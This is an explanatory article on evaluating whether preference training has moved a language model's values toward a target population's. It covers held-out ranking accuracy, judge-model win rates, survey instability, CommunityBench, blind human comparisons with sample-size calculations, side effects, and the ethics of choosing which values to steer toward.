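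Zhao and colleagues' best result with Qwen3-8B was 28.0% accuracy, which they got by scoring every possible stance and separately checking which ones the user's history supported. When they replaced that history with another person's, accuracy fell to 25.7%, but the difference was not statistically conclusive, so it is uncertain how much, if at all, the predictions relied on the user's own history.

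Positions in a technology debate may be harder to infer than broad values. For example, a person who often mentions their church has given a fairly good clue about the kind of condolences they would like. Some forum users may also be unpredictable. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that a chatbot can work out a user's values from past conversations.

The developer can ask the user instead. Verbalized sampling produced the person's stance in 73.2% of cases, and in those cases the person could presumably have recognized it. A chatbot could offer a mourner a religious and a secular reply, or let users state a preference once in their settings. Either option takes some of the user's time, but it doesn't depend on how many other people share their values.

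## Checking whether the model's values have moved

After training, a developer can check in five main ways whether the model's answers have moved closer to what the population wants. The developer can measure how well the system ranks comparisons it has not seen, have a judge model compare the trained model's answers with the original's, give the trained model a values questionnaire, or examine its answers to everyday prompts. Members of the population can also choose between the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which.

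### Ranking answers well and writing them badly

For the first check, the developer sets some comparisons aside before training and later counts how often the reward model, or the language model itself after DPO, scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. High accuracy shows that the choices follow a pattern and that the model has learned it. Zhang and colleagues used held-out comparisons only to decide which version of each DPO model to keep.

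A model can rank answers almost perfectly and still be unable to write one. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B to rank lists of four driving decisions by how severe their consequences would be. It put the best answer first on 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. When it had to write an answer, it repeated the meaningless fragment "textt" in almost every sample.

The cause was a change in the internal numbers from which the model computes its next word. Training shifted these numbers in nearly the same way for chosen and rejected answers. A ranking loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so almost nothing limited the shared shift. In four runs that collapsed, the shift alone lowered the log-probability of both answers by 15 to 65 per token, but changed the gap between them by at most 2.7 on average. The shift also boosted one token, which the model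 began writing once the boost exceeded the original model's preference for a normal word. When the researchers subtracted half of the shift's effect while the driving model was writing, the share of broken answers on 60 prompts fell from 100% to zero.

Li and colleagues also compared 17 versions of Llama-2 trained on UltraFeedback with different losses and settings. Each version generated one answer to each of 300 held-out prompts, and two public reward models scored these answers against the starting model's. Versions that ranked answers more accurately in unseen comparisons tended to score higher than the starting model less often, with correlations of -0.78 under one reward model and -0.79 under the other.

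These results don't show that accurate ranking usually ruins a model. The 17 versions started from models without instruction training, and no people judged the answers. Training with ordinary DPO caused no collapse, and the resulting answers beat the starting model's on 66 to 68% of prompts. The loss that caused most of the collapses keeps widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers until it reaches about 42 per token, compared with 0.3 for DPO at its usual setting. But a model can get worse without an obvious collapse. Li and colleagues used SimPO to train a model that had already been through SFT. Its answers won 63% of comparisons after the usual amount of training and 34% after three times as much, though none of the later samples were repetitive or nearly empty.

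DPO has a related weakness in theory. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a case in which each answer appears in only one pair and has its own parameter. The DPO loss then reaches its minimum whenever every rejected answer has zero probability and every chosen answer has some probability, however small. Almost all the probability can therefore go to answers outside the data. The weight β can slow this down but can't change where training ends up.

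Suppose the original model gives a religious condolence 4% of the time, a secular one 90% and something else 6%. Annotators choose the religious one. After training, the probability of the religious condolence is 0.1% and that of the secular one is one in a billion. The first has fallen by a factor of 40 and the second by a factor of 900 million, so the model ranks the pair correctly. With β at 0.1, the loss is about a quarter of what it was, even though 99.9% of the replies are now something nobody compared.

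Asking more people about the same pair would not fix this, because their choices determine only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, not their combined probability. Real models share parameters between answers and stop training early, so the theorem shows what the DPO loss allows, not what usually happens. A developer still has to look at what the model writes.

### What a judge model's win rate measures

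A judge model can evaluate new text, and Zhang and colleagues used one for all their steering results. The same judge had labeled the training data, so it would be useful to check the results with a second judge from another company, using a separately written definition. Members of the population should also label a sample of answers, because the judge's reported accuracy measures only its agreement with the researchers.

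In the audit of untuned models, the judge's instructions for the survival to self-expression axis called the less self-expressive answer "more traditional", a term that belongs to the other axis. This looks like a copying mistake. The judge still classified most of the labeled answers correctly, and the instructions for the steering experiments don't contain the mistake.

Random mistakes by a judge make a change look smaller than it is. If the tuned model's true win rate is 0.55 and the judge picks the wrong answer 22% of the time, the measured win rate is about 0.53. Consistent mistakes, such as a bias toward certain phrases, can make the change look larger.

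### Why value surveys give unstable results

Surveys are attractive because human answers already exist for many countries. A developer could give the model questions from the World Values Survey before and after training and see whether its answers move toward those of the target population. But a model's answers can depend heavily on how the questions are presented.

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examines the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic and a social axis based on how much they agree with a list of statements. Most earlier studies had forced models to pick one of the test's options. Models gave substantially different answers when they weren't forced to choose, and their answers also changed depending on how they were forced and how the statements were paraphrased. The results changed again when models could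 answer in their own words.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions with human answers from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average effect of these changes was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. A change in question format could therefore be mistaken for a shift toward another culture's values.

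They also tested values less directly, using 600 pairs of cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. They changed four parts of the task:

- whether the model compared two letters or rated each one separately
- whether the rating scale had four, five or six points
- whether the model acted as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach
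- whether it had to explain its reasoning before giving a rating

Each change significantly affected the ratings on at least three of six value dimensions. Changing the role gives the weakest evidence of inconsistency, because a manager and an applicant might reasonably judge a letter differently. The effect sizes for the first and last changes are also hard to interpret, because the published formula multiplies each group's average by its share of the sample before subtracting. Groups of unequal size can therefore seem to differ when their averages are equal.

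Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of human lives in 11 countries. It favored some countries over others on a four-point scale without a neutral option, but chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale that included one. A survey without a neutral option can therefore make a very slight leaning look like a firm value.

Khan and colleagues asked models to answer as people from a given country. Even with prompts optimized on half the questions, the models' answers were on average 1.94 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. Some of this gap probably comes from the comparison itself, because a country's answer averages over many people while a model picks one option. A single citizen's answers could also be far from the average.

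Results on one value are also a weak basis for predicting results on others. When Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by one or two of the six dimensions, the groups matched those based on all six little better than chance. This was true of both human and model answers.

They note that their set of experiments is limited, and they don't conclude that surveys are worthless. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Rozado in which models leaned in the same political direction across different questionnaires. The direction of a leaning may therefore be more stable than its size. A developer could give both models the same questions in several formats and count only shifts that appear in most formats.

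Stable answers can still be misleading about how well a model has adapted to a population. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) asked models to represent many countries and found that the answers for all of them were close together, near the middle of almost every scale. Such a model seems to fit a moderate country well even though it has barely adapted to it. The developer should therefore check whether the answers moved toward the population's, as well as how close they are to them.

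### Answers to everyday prompts

Ordinary requests are closer to what users send. Zhang and colleagues gave everyday prompts to 21 untuned models but tested their steered models on PRISM's prompts, which are mainly about values. Their results therefore don't show how often a model tuned toward traditional values would write a traditional wedding toast.

Repeating the audit on a steered model would also show which of two opposing values its answers favor, which a win rate can't. Suppose the original model is strongly secular and the tuned one mildly secular. The tuned model could win every comparison with the original on traditional values without ever giving a traditional answer. The audit would still put it on the secular side, because the judge compares each reply with a fixed, balanced answer.

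For smaller groups, a developer could use Lin and Wei's *CommunityBench* (2026), a set of 12,149 test items from 6,919 Reddit communities. A model has to do four things:

- pick the reply that a described community would like best
- predict how the community's support divides among several replies
- write a reply that suits the community
- identify the community from its pattern of support

The best of 17 models picked the preferred reply from an average of about four options 40% of the time. Accuracy was lower for communities with fewer subscribers, which may include many of the populations that default answers serve poorly.

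DeepSeek-R1 picked the preferred reply only 32% of the time but had the highest score for writing one. So a model can also be good at writing preferred replies but poor at choosing them. However, the test limited answers to 1,024 tokens, and a model that reasons at length might use these up before it chooses.

For CommunityBench, Lin and Wei estimate preferences from Reddit votes instead of asking community members what they think of a model's answers. Outsiders can vote too, and people may vote for a comment because it was early or funny. Reddit publishes only the difference between votes for and against a comment, so Lin and Wei have to estimate the totals. Three language models judge the written replies, and one of them, GPT-4o, is also one of the 17 models tested. The benchmark measures whether a model can follow a description of a community, so it provides little evidence of whether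 training has changed the values the model expresses by default.

### Letting the population choose

The most direct test is to show members of the population one answer from each model, in random order and without labels, and ask which they prefer. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Bhatia and colleagues report such a test of their steered models. The people in Zhang and colleagues' survey judged only prepared answers.

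The participants should write at least some of the prompts themselves. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people in their survey judged answers to other people's questions and might use different criteria for their own. Participants should also be able to say that two answers are equally good or that both are bad.

The number of choices required depends on how small a change the developer wants to detect. Suppose the true win rate is 0.55. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 0.50 at the 5% significance level, with no ties, the developer needs

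n = [(1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(0.55 · 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

comparisons. Here 1.96 sets the significance level, 0.84 sets the 80% chance, and 0.05 is the difference between the two rates. If 40% of comparisons are ties and the tuned model wins 55% of the rest, the total rises to about 1,300. The formula also assumes independent choices. If each person makes ten choices with a correlation of 0.1, the developer needs about 1,480 choices without ties, from roughly 150 people.

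Large changes can be detected with far fewer choices. Detecting a true win rate of 0.70 takes only about 47 independent choices, so if people liked the steered models as much as the judge's scores suggest, a small panel would probably show it.

A preference for the tuned model among members of the population doesn't prove that its values moved toward theirs, because everyone might like the new answers for being clearer. The developer can check this by also asking people outside the population. If both groups prefer the tuned model equally, its advantage probably has little to do with the population's values. Detecting a difference of five percentage points between the groups takes about 1,570 independent choices from each.

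### Side effects to test

Even when members prefer the new answers to questions about values, the model may have become worse at other things. Its answers to factual questions, calculations and writing tasks should be as accurate and useful as before. Someone also has to read samples. Models can collapse into refusals, and in some of the runs in *ECHO*, the text turned into strings of unrelated words, which the usual counts of repetition did not detect.

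The judge may have rewarded caricatures of the group during training, so members of the group should say whether an answer sounds like something they would want or like an outsider's idea of them.

The test should include prompts that have nothing to do with the value, such as converting a recipe to metric units. The two models should usually tie on these. Zhang and colleagues don't report separate results for such prompts, and their win rates cover only the target value. A model tuned toward traditional values may also have moved toward survival values, so the developer should measure both axes.

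PRISM is almost entirely in English, so the steering experiments provide almost no evidence about other languages. Some untuned models already express different values in Hindi than in English, and the same training could have too little effect in one language and too much in another. Native speakers should compare the two models in every language the population uses.

The steering experiments also used only the first message of each conversation. A model might begin with a suitable religious condolence and return to its secular default after the mourner replies, or it might bring up faith in every later message. Participants should continue the conversation for several turns before they choose.

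### Which values should a developer steer toward?

Passing all these checks would show that a model expresses a population's values, but not that it should. In the steering experiments, the judge's instructions associate survival values with low trust, low tolerance and a relatively ethnocentric outlook. Self-expression values include supporting gender equality and welcoming foreigners. Picking the answer closer to survival values may therefore reward suspicion of outsiders. A high win rate doesn't show which part of the definition the model learned.

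Some people would let developers steer toward any population's values. The default model isn't neutral, so refusing to steer it leaves people with values someone else chose. Lin and Wei argue that a single standard for everyone often marginalizes the norms of minorities. The people who decide which values are acceptable may also share the default model's leanings. A model that can express an unpopular view is also useful to people who reject that view but want to understand it.

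The case for limits is largely that a model's values can affect people other than its user. A religious condolence mainly affects the mourner who receives it, but a model whose outputs reflect distrust of foreigners could harm people who never agreed to use it, such as job applicants screened by an employer. Averaging a population's views may also obscure the members who would suffer from its less tolerant ones.

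Zhang and colleagues favor some limits on steering, citing Kirk and colleagues (2024) on the importance of bounds on personalization, but they don't specify where the bounds should be. They see the ability to represent different preferences as an intermediate step that other methods can build on, and do not recommend steering models toward any and all preferences as an end goal.

People also disagree about what is harmful. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate 150 requests to an AI system from harmless to extremely harmful, with an emphasis on borderline cases. Requests involving immediate dangers, such as crime or harm to children, tended to get higher ratings than those involving psychological or social harm. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings on average, while more educated, male or liberal participants gave lower ones. By themselves,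 these and other personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, while the content of the requests explained 27%. People may therefore agree more easily on banning help with violence than on how much ethnocentrism is acceptable in an answer about immigration.

A developer can avoid part of the dispute by separating the attitudes that make up survival values. Attitudes to security and to foreigners may be correlated across a population, but someone who wants cautious financial advice doesn't necessarily want an intolerant chatbot. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, for example, the survival version of the letter to a friend expressed no hostility to anyone. The developer could use candidates that emphasize security without ethnocentrism, then measure the model's tolerance separately before and after training.
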